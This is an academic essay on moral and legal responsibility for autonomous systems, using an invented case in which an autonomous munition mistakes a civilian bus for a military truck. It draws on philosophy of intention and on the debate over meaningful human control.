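# Responsibility for autonomous systems across time and causal distance

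## What it takes to be responsible for what a machine does

Responsibility for autonomous systems is a topic in moral philosophy, law and the ethics of engineering. An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a human deciding each one, such as some self-driving cars and some weapons. People build these machines, write the rules for their use and switch them on, often long before the machines act and without knowing exactly what they will do. If a machine then harms someone, it can be hard to say which of those people is responsible, or in what sense.

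The convoy case is an invented example. Years before the attack, a defence ministry sets the rules for using autonomous weapons. Two years before the attack, a developer trains the target classifier, the software that sorts camera images into categories such as "military truck". On the evening before the attack, a commander who expects an enemy supply convoy approves strikes on military trucks within a set area. At 06:00 an operator launches a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles over an area until its sensors register a matching target and then dives into it. At 11:40 the munition hits a civilian bus that the classifier has labelled a military truck, killing passengers, although nobody has made a decision about that bus.

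The munition is an autonomous weapon because, once someone has activated it, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Diplomats who negotiate over these weapons count it as autonomous even though the commander chose the type of target. The United Nations expert group on the weapons worked from a *Rolling text* (2025) about weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target". According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair later said the group understood its description to include weapons for which humans fix a class of targets and the system determines which objects within the class to attack. The chair contrasted this with a particular formation that the personnel have identified themselves. So a munition set to attack "military trucks in this area" is autonomous, while one set to attack "those six trucks" might not be. The chair told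 a United Nations preparatory committee that the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The case, a weapon that hunts for trucks among civilian traffic, goes somewhat beyond ordinary practice. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of December 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons, but mostly against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC also sees a trend towards looser limits on where, and against what, armed forces may use them, and that trend leads to weapons like the one in this case.

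### Distance in time and distance in causes

Temporal distance is the time between a human decision and the behaviour it helped cause. It is five hours and forty minutes for the operator, a night and a morning for the commander, and two years for the developer. Causal distance is the number and kind of steps, human or mechanical, between a decision and an outcome. Only the munition's workings come between the operator and the bus. The commander's approval, the operator's launch and then the munition come between the developer and the bus. The kind of step matters as well as the number because a human step, unlike most mechanical steps, gives another person a chance to check or refuse.

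In the convoy case, distance in time and causal distance grow together, which makes them easy to confuse. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus distinguishes them in *Distance, weapons technology and humanity in armed conflict*, an essay for the ICRC's blog. A landmine that a soldier buries today may kill someone in twenty years, with hardly any steps in between. The American nuclear deterrent depends on a long chain of command, but the whole chain can run in a few minutes.

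Physical and psychological distance are distinct from temporal and causal distance, and from each other. A drone operator may sit thousands of miles from the target and still develop post-traumatic stress. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, killers stood within arm's reach of neighbours whom they called cockroaches. Leveringhaus also imagines a general who watches his troops attack enemy tanks on his orders. The general is causally distant because others carry out the attack, but he need not be psychologically distant, because he sees it happen. Psychological distance may make people more willing to do wrong, whereas temporal and causal distance raise the question of whether people are responsible for the eventual outcome at all, however they felt about it.

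### Control and knowledge

Before blaming someone, philosophers usually ask whether the person controlled what they did and knew what they were doing. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Aristotle required both that the action originate in the agent, without outside compulsion, and that the agent be aware of what they are doing or bringing about. Philosophers today usually treat control and knowledge as each necessary and together sufficient for moral responsibility, according to the same encyclopedia's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). A minority, listed in the notes to that entry, count knowledge as part of control or deny that it is a separate condition.

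Knowledge is the more complicated of the two. The 2018 entry describes a man called John who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John took the button for a light switch, he did not know what he was doing under the description that matters, and this seems to excuse him unless his ignorance was his own fault. The operator at 06:00 is in a similar position. The operator would accept "launching a munition at military trucks" as a description of the launch, but has no idea that "killing bus passengers" also describes it. The operator's case is harder because John could have looked at the treadmill, whereas at 06:00 the bus may still have been in its depot.

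Philosophers disagree about how much foresight responsibility requires. Some, such as Michael Zimmerman, require a belief that an event of exactly the kind that occurred could result. Others, such as John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini, require only a more general belief, such as that someone might get hurt. Quite possibly nobody in the chain had something like a misidentified bus in mind, as the stricter view requires. But it would be strange if none of the four had ever thought that the munition might hit civilians, which is enough on the looser view. Many philosophers ask instead what the person could reasonably have foreseen, so people who never considered the risk but should have can also be responsible.

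A related dispute is whether the thought must be conscious at the time. A developer might never think about buses while training the classifier, but would have said "yes, of course it could confuse them" if a colleague had asked. Some hold that this developer lacks the awareness that responsibility requires, while others hold that the dormant belief counts as that awareness.

Temporal distance mainly reduces how much users know about the situation in which a system will act. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to purely civilian use before the strike. An attacker who had every fact right at launch could therefore be wrong by the time of impact. The error in the convoy case is different, because the classifier mislabelled a bus that had been civilian all along. Still, nobody at 06:00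 could know which vehicles would be on the road at 11:40. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) argues more generally that users of autonomous weapons probably will not know whom or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

Time alone does not take away control. An operator has plenty of time to reconsider in almost six hours, but reconsidering helps only if the operator can recall the munition. Leveringhaus argues that a decision to kill is so grave that whoever makes it should keep the opportunity to reconsider, even if the target is lawful.

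Causal distance mainly weakens control, because at every later step something or someone else also affects the result. The developer can influence which images the classifier labels as trucks, but has no say over which area the commander approves or whether the operator launches. Leveringhaus worries that when a long chain ends in a war crime, it may be difficult to establish who did what, and that even with a complete record, each person might have contributed too little to bear responsibility for the crime.

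The pairing is approximate. Causal distance also limits what the developer knows, since the developer cannot know on which road, or in which war, someone will use the software. And the ministry, which is furthest away and knows least about this bus, was the only party in the chain that controlled whether such weapons may fly over civilian traffic.

On a common account of responsibility for outcomes, distance in time or in causal steps can excuse someone only by affecting their control, their knowledge or the causal link. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* quotes a principle to this effect from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. Applied to the case, it implies that if the operator is responsible for the launch, the launch causes the deaths, and the operator meets the conditions on knowledge, then the operator is also responsible for the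 deaths. The principle sets no limit on the number of hours or steps between the launch and the deaths.

Andrew Khoury holds that only the moral quality of what a person wills can make them blameworthy, never what follows from it. If a second operator did exactly the same at 06:00 but their munition found a real military truck, the two operators would be equally blameworthy or equally innocent, because everything relevant to that verdict was complete before either munition left the ground. On this view, the six hours are less troubling than they first look.

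### Several things that "responsible" can mean

As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) complain in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, arguments about machines often go astray because people don't specify what they mean by "responsibility". The thinnest sense is causal. The operator, the classifier and the commander's approval are all causally responsible for the strike because they all helped to bring it about. Blame requires more. Someone who causes an explosion by flipping a switch may be blameless if they had no reason to expect it.

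Moral responsibility has at least three senses. An action is attributable to a person when it reflects that person's values and commitments. A person is answerable for an action when others can rightly ask them to explain or justify it. A person is accountable, in the philosopher Gary Watson's sense, when it is fair to hold them to a demand and to blame or sanction them if they fail to meet it. Authors use these terms differently, especially "answerability".

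*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) illustrates the differences with an example. Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects an applicant called April, and a panel finds him responsible for ethnic discrimination. The panel might mean that Herbert is prejudiced, that he has to explain the decision, or that he deserves blame for it. In a second version, which Kozlovski takes from Baum and colleagues, Herbert follows the advice of an accredited computer system whose bias he cannot detect. None of the three meanings seems to fit this version, because the rejection expresses no prejudice of his, he cannot say why the system advised it, and he did not know enough to deserve blame.

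The operator seems much like the second Herbert. The strike shows no contempt for bus passengers, and the operator can explain the launch but not the classifier's label for the bus. But the parallel holds only if the operator, like Herbert, had good reason to believe that the system was sound. If the operator had heard of earlier mistakes with buses, the excuse would be much weaker.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "moral accountability" for the duty to explain oneself, which is close to what other philosophers call "answerability". Because usage varies, it is safer to use "culpability" for responsibility that makes blame or punishment fitting, and "answerability" for the kind that consists in owing others an explanation or justification.

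Legal liability is a separate matter for the courts. Under strict liability, a party may have to pay without having been at fault, so a ministry could owe the passengers' families compensation even if no official did anything blameworthy. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues write in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) that moral and legal responsibility for automated systems often overlap but never fully coincide.

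### Four gaps

A responsibility gap occurs when a system does harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 for machines that learn, and other philosophers soon applied it to autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described only a gap in culpability, which they distinguish from three other kinds of responsibility gap.

| Gap | What is missing | In the convoy case |
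| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame, given what they intended, knew or controlled | All four people can truthfully say that they could not have predicted or prevented the strike on this bus. |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain to one another what they did and why | The operator cannot tell the commander why the classifier labelled a bus a truck. |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their conduct to a public forum | The ministry cannot tell a parliamentary inquiry how the classifier works, because the manufacturer will not disclose it. |
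| Active responsibility | People who see their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The developer treats a good score on test images as the whole job and never asks about buses. |

Active responsibility concerns future conduct, whereas culpability and the two forms of accountability concern past events, so a gap in active responsibility can open years before anyone launches a system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe two ways this can happen. Some people do not recognise the duty, like a technology manager who sincerely believes that her product's side effects are not her concern. Others recognise it but cannot fulfil it. Their example is military personnel who know that they must obey international law but use a new AI-based weapon illegally because they lack the training, or the strength to resist pressure from superiors.

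These problems can arise without a machine that learns. Large bureaucracies have long produced harms for which no single official deserves blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Learning systems add opacity and unpredictability. Whether "responsibility gap" is a sound concept is also disputed. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues for replacing it with two narrower concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

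Meaningful human control, the usual name for what would prevent such gaps, is control strong enough to leave humans responsible for what a system does. Its exact content is disputed. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Kozlovski explains that it includes the word "meaningful" because a person supervising a system that runs far faster than they can follow may have no real influence on it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues require that the system behave according to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, which they call tracking, and that any potentially dangerous event lead back to a human actor, which they call tracing. They do not require anyone to steer the system directly.

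## Intentions formed early and intentions formed at the moment of action

Nobody in the convoy case decided anything about the bus. Whether the commander or the operator still intended what happened depends partly on what an intention is. Philosophers of action study that question, and many of the concepts in later models of human control over machines come from their work.

### Three uses of "intention"

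Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) begins with three uses of the word. People do things intentionally, as when the operator presses the launch button on purpose. They act with a further intention, as when the operator presses it to hit enemy trucks. And they intend to do things later, as the commander does the evening before. These look like three meanings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) applies to them Anscombe's remark that if we are tempted to find several senses in a word that clearly has one, we are pretty much in the dark about the concept.

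Anscombe identifies intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a person's reason. Someone who answers "for no particular reason" still accepts the question, but someone who answers "I did not know I was doing that" rejects it. The operator can answer "Why did you launch?" but has to reject "Why did you attack a bus?" because they did not know they were doing that.

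Her main example is a man working a pump handle. He moves his arm to pump water, pumps water to fill a house's supply, and fills the supply to poison the people who live there. Each description gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame, quotes the further detail that the poison builds up unnoticed until nobody can cure its effects. So this example also has a long delay between the man's action and the harm.

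Anscombe does not treat a person's reasons as causes of their movements. She holds that motives are not causes at all, and that calling an action intentional does not mention an extra feature it had at the time. Setting out someone's practical reasoning describes an order among reasons rather than a series of mental events. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) adapt her work to self-driving cars in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*. On their reading, we need the concept of intention mainly to make sense of behaviour, and physical explanations can deal with the causes of that behaviour.

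Anscombe's approach is convenient when the behaviour is a machine's. If an intention had to be an event in somebody's head just before the movement, nobody had one at 11:40. On her approach, we can still ask what the movement was for. If the munition had dived at a real truck, the commander could have said that the dive was meant to stop the convoy.

### Plans and norms

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, starts from intentions for the future, which Anscombe had treated as less basic than intentional action. People settle things in advance so that they can coordinate what they do over time and with one another. Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, quotes Bratman's later list of three facts about intentions, that they control conduct, have inertia, and serve as inputs to further reasoning. A commander who has settled on the strikes will order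 them unless something intervenes, will not reopen the matter at midnight without a reason, and will go on to work out the area and the hour. Sinhababu argues that desires and beliefs can explain all of this without a separate state of intention, though little in the convoy case depends on whether this is right.

Intentions also constrain one another. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, even if he knows he cannot do both. But it would be irrational for him to intend both, because the two intentions could not fit into one plan that he believes possible. Similarly, a commander cannot rationally intend to strike every truck on a road while intending to send friendly trucks down it.

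Plans usually start out sketchy. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains in discussing Bratman's later work that the planner has to fill them in with workable smaller plans when the time comes. The commander's plan covers "military trucks in this area", and a person or a system still has to choose a particular truck and the moment to act.

In a 1992 passage that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio quote, Alfred Mele called intentions about what one is doing now "proximal" and intentions about the non-immediate future "distal". His distinction is only about time, but later writers also use "distal" for reasons that are more general. Intentions that are distal in Mele's sense are usually more general too, but not always. A plan made overnight to hit six particular trucks at a particular bridge would be distant in time but quite specific.

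Joseph Raz argued in 1975, according to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, that rules and norms are important reasons for action because, like plans, they coordinate and structure more proximal intentions. If the ministry had ruled years earlier that nobody may use these munitions near bus routes, it would have settled a question for the commander much as the commander settled one for the operator. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place intentions, plans and norms on a single scale, from the intention to brake up to the law.

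### One movement, many descriptions

A man moves his finger, which flicks a switch, lights a room and alerts a prowler. We can say that he moved his finger, lit the room or alerted the prowler, whether or not he knew the prowler was there. Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because we can stretch or squeeze the description of an action to include more or fewer of its results. Davidson's *Agency* makes the effect depend on whether the person did something intentionally under some description. A naval officer who presses a button to order tea, and so fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, has sunk the ship because he pressed the button intentionally, which would not be true if a wave had thrown him against it.

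The operator meets this condition, having launched on purpose, so on Davidson's account the operator killed the passengers, though not intentionally. In Davidson's example, a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Her killing him is the same event as her moving her hand, and takes no longer, because she does nothing more while the poison takes effect. By the same reasoning, the operator killed the passengers at 06:00, although nobody could truthfully have described the launch as a killing until after the impact.

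It is less clear that the commander killed them. In a footnote, Davidson considers Jones, who intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford intentionally. Jones certainly did not shoot Clifford, and we may or may not want to say that Jones killed him. The accordion effect seems to weaken when the next step is another person's deliberate act. The commander's approval works through an operator, while the operator's launch works only through a machine.

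This assumes that the munition is more like the poison than like Smith. It selects a target but, on any ordinary view of such weapons, has no intentions. Davidson says that when a batter hits a ball through a window, the batter broke the window and the bat did not. The bat would presumably still be an instrument even if it could sort windows into types.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio credit the accordion effect to Davidson but apply it to a series of reasons, like the pumping man's. In their example, a car turns right because its driver wants to leave the motorway, to get home, and to be rested for work tomorrow. Davidson's series consists of results, including results that nobody wanted, and he warns that it does not show in what respect an act is intentional. The passengers' death belongs to the series of results that starts with the launch, but not to the series of reasons for launching.

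### The right result in the wrong way

Davidson, unlike Anscombe, holds that acting for a reason means that the reason caused the action. In *Freedom to Act*, an essay in the same collection, he describes a case that poses a problem for this view. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do this. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His desire and belief caused the very movement they gave him a reason to make, but he never chose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

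The causal chain can also deviate outside the body. In an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that a killing is intentional only if events roughly follow the killer's own reasoning, from trigger to bullet to wound. Davidson is unsure whether this condition handles the pig case. He thinks no condition of this kind can handle the climber case, and despairs of spelling out the "right way" for attitudes to cause actions. Keil defends that pessimism in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, while *On deviant causal chains* (2009) argues that no general criterion is needed.

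The strike on the bus is a case of a failed plan, not a deviant chain, because the result the commander wanted never occurred. But suppose the classifier had learned to recognise military trucks by their canvas covers, and at 11:40 the munition had found a real enemy truck and dived at it because of the canvas. The commander would have got the result the plan called for, but would it have come about in the right way?

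Armstrong's test gives different answers depending on how closely we compare events with the commander's reasoning. The broad sequence of launch, search, recognition and dive matched that reasoning, but the details did not, because what the munition reacted to had nothing to do with the truck's being military. The commander's reasoning probably didn't include that level of detail, however. McDonnell offers a sharper test in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, arguing that well-known deviant chains violate a constraint of proportionality, roughly that a cause should include what mattered to its effect and nothing more. Here the canvas mattered, and a hay wagon under canvas would have drawn the munition just as well, so the dive was not, in the relevant sense, a response to a military truck.

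Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, proposes giving up causal theories and starting from the idea that control identifies agency. That fits the worry about the munition rather well. If nobody could recall or redirect it after 06:00, nobody was guiding it at 11:40, whatever it hit and however well it selected its target.

The machine makes Davidson's problem easier in one respect. A human pilot gets from "hit military trucks" to "hit that one" in his own mind, where Davidson thought it impossible to specify the right way for an intention to cause an action. In the munition, software handles this step. Engineers can test whether a canvas cover changes the label, and the ministry can refuse to buy the classifier if it does. For a machine, "the right way" could then reasonably mean that its choices depend on the features the human plan was about. This is close to what Santoni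 de Sio and colleagues call tracking.

### When nobody forms the last intention

A distal intention normally works through the same person's later proximal intentions. Someone who decides in the morning to drive home that evening will later decide, with the road in view, to brake for a particular cyclist and turn at a particular junction. In the convoy case, the last intention any human formed was the operator's at 06:00. It was proximal to the launch but distal to the strike.

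People can lack a detailed intention even when no autonomous system is involved. Bratman describes a basketball player who intends to take a jump shot but does not separately intend to stop on the left foot, because a skilled player plans at a level of abstraction that suits the skill. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that we often hold distal reasons without any proximal ones. For example, a person who takes a train or a taxi intends to arrive somewhere but forms no intentions about speed or braking. In these cases, however, the player's trained body fills in the details of the shot, and a driver controls the taxi. In a driverless taxi, nobody decides to brake.

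The munition removes the point at which someone can compare the plan with the facts. Bratman's requirement that intentions be consistent with beliefs is most useful when a planner fills in a sketchy plan, because by then the planner knows more. A person looking at the road at 11:40 with the intention "hit military trucks" would have had to form the further intention "hit that", and could not sensibly have done so while believing that it was a bus. The munition instead checked an image against a classifier. It also changes the plan's inertia. People resist reconsidering their plans only to some extent, and will do so for a good enough reason, but once the operator has launched a munition that nobody can recall, the plan goes ahead even if everyone who made it has changed their mind.

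### What the commander intended

Did the commander intend this strike, a strike of this type, or neither? It depends on the description.

| Description | Did it happen at 11:40? | Did the commander intend it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A strike that stops the supply convoy | No | Yes, as the purpose of the plan |
| A strike on a military truck in the area | No | Yes, though on no truck in particular |
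| A strike on a vehicle that the munition labels a military truck | Yes | Yes, if the commander had the labelling in mind as the means; otherwise the commander only expected it |
| A strike on this bus | Yes | No |

The second row would be much the same if the munition had hit a real truck. The commander would have intended a strike on a truck, but not on that particular truck. Bratman gives a similar case, in which someone shoots at a target knowing that it is either target 1 or target 2, but not which. If it turns out to be target 1, the shooter has intentionally hit one of the two targets, but has not intentionally hit target 1.

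The third row is the most open to dispute. A commander who relies on the labels wants the munition to hit labelled vehicles only on the assumption that they are trucks, and so does not intend to hit a mislabelled bus. A critic could object that the commander has adopted the labels as the definition of the target, and so intends to hit whatever gets the label, but this goes too far. In Davidson's example, an officer aims a torpedo at a ship he thinks is the *Tirpitz* and sinks the *Bismarck*. He meant to sink the ship he was aiming at, but he did not mean to sink the *Bismarck*. The commander's position is similar, except that the officer was at least aiming at a particular ship.

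A commander would be in a different position if they knew that tests had shown the classifier regularly mistaking buses for trucks, and that a bus route crossed the area. Bratman discusses a runner who knows that a marathon will wear down their sneakers, a family heirloom. The runner does not intend to wear them down and does nothing to make sure it happens, but if the runner notices the wear and keeps going, we would probably say that they wore the sneakers down intentionally. Bratman's explanation is that our interest in holding people responsible influences which actions we call intentional, whereas what someone intends is a fact about their mind. A commander who expected the munition to hit a bus could therefore count as having brought that about intentionally without having intended it.

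Indifference to a side effect complicates this. Anscombe imagines that her man at the pump knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. On her definition, that answer does not make the poisoning intentional. Bratman leaves open whether a person must be "not indifferent" to a side effect for it to count as intentional. Nothing here implies that not caring about bus passengers improves a commander's moral position, which would be perverse. Bratman quotes Henry Sidgwick's observation that people cannot escape responsibility for bad consequences they foresaw by saying they did not desire them. Criminal law has its own categories of intent for such cases.

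### Subordinates and traps

People who find the munition puzzling often compare it to a subordinate. Suppose the commander had sent a pilot with the same instruction, to hit military trucks in the area. Hubbs (2016), in *Anscombe on Intentions and Commands*, explains that on Anscombe's account, accepting an order requires forming an intention to do what it specifies. An order can then go wrong in at least two ways: the subordinate refuses it, or accepts it and fails to carry it out. A pilot might also have mistaken the bus for a truck. But a pilot who recognized it as a bus could have refused to attack, or understood that the order did not cover it.

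The operator accepted an order to launch and carried it out correctly. The munition cannot accept or refuse an order, so after 06:00 there was no one who could refuse.

The comparison also makes the deaths look further from the commander and the operator than they are. When Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, we hesitate to say that Jones killed Clifford, because Smith did the shooting. With an autonomous system, there is no other person who does the shooting. An official who says "we only gave the instructions, the system chose the target" is using an excuse that works, when it works at all, because another person made the choice.

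Someone who stretches a tripwire across a path and leaves has done everything they are going to do, like Davidson's queen, and the mechanism does the rest. They form no intention about the particular person who comes along. People have killed this way for a very long time, and few would say that the lack of a proximal intention about the victim is enough to excuse them.

But a trap is also a poor match, because its setter knows that it goes off when anything pulls the wire hard enough. Perhaps nobody, including the developer, can state the rule the munition's classifier uses to identify trucks, and the commander knows less about it than the developer does. The setter also chooses the exact spot for the trap, while the munition searches a whole area for hours.

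The larger difference is in what the two people intend. Someone who sets a tripwire to kill whoever comes down the path has a plan that includes a passing farmer. The commander planned to attack military trucks, so the bus was not part of the plan. The more selective a weapon is meant to be, the more often its user can truthfully say they did not intend its mistakes.

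## Whether a system's behaviour follows human reasons

A munition that finds the right truck because of its canvas cover has hit the target without responding to what made the truck a target. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a condition called tracking that rules this out. A system tracks human reasons if it would have behaved differently had those reasons been different. They built the condition from a theory of responsibility and a theory of knowledge.

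### From people to machines

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are morally responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. The process that leads to the action, which they call the mechanism, must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia might see a person in the street who needs help, agree that they ought to help, and be unable to step outside. Their mechanism does not respond to a reason they accept. A neighbour who stays in out of laziness has a mechanism that does respond to reasons, because in many other circumstances the neighbour would see a good reason to go out, and go. The neighbour need not be able to bring about those circumstances, which only show what the actual mechanism is like.

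Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on philosophers who hold that minds extend into tools, and treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. In the convoy case, the mechanism would include the ministry's rules, the commander's approval, the operator's launch and the munition's classifier. The question is then whether the whole mechanism responds to reasons, so nobody has to decide whether a munition can have reasons of its own. For machines, the requirement that the mechanism be the person's own becomes the tracing condition.

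To say what "responds" means, they turn to Robert Nozick's account of knowledge from 1981. Suppose a tennis fan leaves the room while Federer is about to beat Nadal in the Wimbledon final. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster fills the time with last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The fan comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that Federer is champion. Play resumes and Federer does win. The fan's belief is true and well supported, but it isn't knowledge, because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore requires, besides a true belief, that two conditionals hold:

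- If the proposition were false, the person would not believe it.
- If the proposition were true, the person would believe it.

Even when a belief is already true, the second condition matters because it also covers slightly different situations in which the proposition is still true, so that the belief does not depend on a fluke.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond both to the facts and to the reasons of the people who use it. It should register children at the target if they are there, and not if they aren't. If the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons may change, and the system's behaviour should change with them. More fully, the system must respond to the "human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and people must be able to show and check that it does. A system that fails these conditions might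 still be efficient, and even achieve worthwhile goals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare its behaviour to that of a person on powerful drugs, whose mind causes their movements without rationally controlling them.

### Huskies, wolves and trucks

Their clearest example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well on new photographs by relying on the snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had and the husky pictures lacked. To track the difference between the animals, it would have to label a husky correctly in snow and a wolf correctly on grass. More test photographs of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. For the same reason, a good score on test images does not show that the munition's classifier recognises military trucks.

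We can test the convoy case in the same way, by changing one thing at a time.

| What changes | What should happen | What would happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vehicle in view is a civilian bus | The munition keeps circling | It dives, as it did at 11:40 |
| A military truck has no canvas cover | The munition still dives | If the classifier relies on canvas, the munition ignores the truck |
| Before the launch, the ministry bans these weapons near bus routes | No munition flies over this road | None flies, if the commander and operator obey |
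| At 09:00, the commander calls off the attack | The munition aborts | It aborts only if someone can still reach it |

The ban counts as successful tracking even though the software stays the same, because the people in the mechanism respond to the reasons. After 06:00 they may no longer be able to, and the longer the munition flies, the more time the commander's reasons have to change. A landmine is an extreme case because it still works after the war has ended and the reasons for burying it have disappeared.

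The strike on the bus does not by itself prove that the system failed to track human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for systems that work with probabilities, and say we may need to set a reasonable threshold for how reliable they must be. A system whose classifier mislabels one bus in a million might satisfy the tracking condition even though it killed these passengers, but one that regularly mislabels buses viewed from above in low sun does not. Where to set the threshold is a moral decision, and it could reasonably be stricter for a road with a bus service than for a closed military road.

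Restricting where a system operates can also improve tracking, without better software. They suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if it has a separate lane. The military equivalent would be to use the munition only where there are no buses. They were pessimistic about weapons without such restrictions. Writing in 2018, they thought that robotic weapons could not follow the reasoning that the law of war demands, and that a robot that started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. The munition over the bus route largely fits that description.

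### Control from far away, and for bad ends

The definition of tracking does not mention distance. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell, hold that a human must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda argued in 2016 that commanders can keep control even if no one is involved at the moment of attack, as long as they follow a careful procedure for choosing targets and weapons, such as NATO's. They would then use autonomous weapons only where the weapons will behave as intended.

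Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle that control does not require a person who is close in space and time. Nor does closeness guarantee control, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is present at every decision but has no real influence on any of them. They disagree with Roorda about present practice, because they doubt that commanders understand these weapons well enough.

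On this view, distance weakens control only if it stops the machine's behaviour from depending on what people have reason to do. The delay from night to morning does not weaken the commander's control if nothing relevant changes in that time, or if the munition can respond to whatever does. The commander's control therefore depends on a forecast about the next six hours.

The definition also does not specify which humans' reasons the system should follow. They may be those of a designer or a legislator, so a car that will not speed when its driver wants it to can still be under human control. The reasons may also be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. The weapon does not respond to important moral reasons, but it does respond to hers. They conclude that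 it is under meaningful human control and that she is plainly culpable. Meaningful human control, though necessary for acceptable use, therefore does not guarantee it.

This verdict on the commander is hard to dispute, but it fits awkwardly with a definition based on "moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", because those reasons were against the attack.

### Which reasons, and whose

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the literature on tracking confuses two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is the one a person acts for, which many philosophers take to be a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who carries an umbrella because they wrongly expect rain has a motivating reason to carry it, but no normative one. Most writers on tracking explain it in terms of intentions and plans, which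 are close to motivating reasons.

The difference between motivating and normative reasons could be deadly in the convoy case. Suppose the vehicles on the road really are military trucks but are evacuating patients from a hospital. A munition that dives at one of them does what the commander wanted, and so follows the commander's motivating reasons. The patients' presence is a normative reason not to strike, but the munition does not respond to it.

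Veluwenkamp thinks tracking has to concern normative reasons, because the theory it is based on does. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons: a craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it. If responding to those were enough for control, the addict would be in control. But the addict isn't, because they can't act on the facts that count in favour of stopping.

This is a persuasive reading of Fischer and Ravizza, but it has an odd result for the unlawful commander. Her weapon did not respond to the normative reasons against the attack, so it would fall outside meaningful human control, even though it did exactly what she used it for. Kozlovski raises a related difficulty with a gambler who tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where he will bet his child's college fund. He has strong normative reasons not to go, but it is unclear whether the car should refuse to take him. We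 seem to want some systems to do what people have good reason to do, and others to do what people ask, within limits.

Veluwenkamp's other objection concerns responsibility. Some reasons are agent-relative, meaning that they essentially refer to the person who has them, like a reason to visit someone because she is your mother. Others are agent-neutral, like a reason to visit someone because it would make the world happier. On classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp argues as follows:

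- An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system does harm.
- According to its proponents, tracking plays an important part in this.
- If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part, because no set of reasons belongs to the operator rather than the designer.

It follows that the framework, as its proponents present it, is incompatible with any moral theory on which all normative reasons are agent-neutral. To support the first premise, Veluwenkamp imagines an account on which a weapon is under control if it always picks the option with the fewest casualties. That is an admirable goal, but if the weapon kills someone unjustly, the account does not help determine who is responsible.

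The problem remains even if utilitarianism is false. If a vehicle is full of civilians, the commander, the operator, the developer and the ministry all have a reason to prevent the strike, and many people who reject utilitarianism would agree.

Veluwenkamp sees three options for defenders of tracking. They could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would commit an engineering framework to one side of a large dispute in ethics. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone because they are mental states, but they would then lose the support of the theory of responsibility they started from. The third option, which Veluwenkamp prefers, is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use tracing instead.

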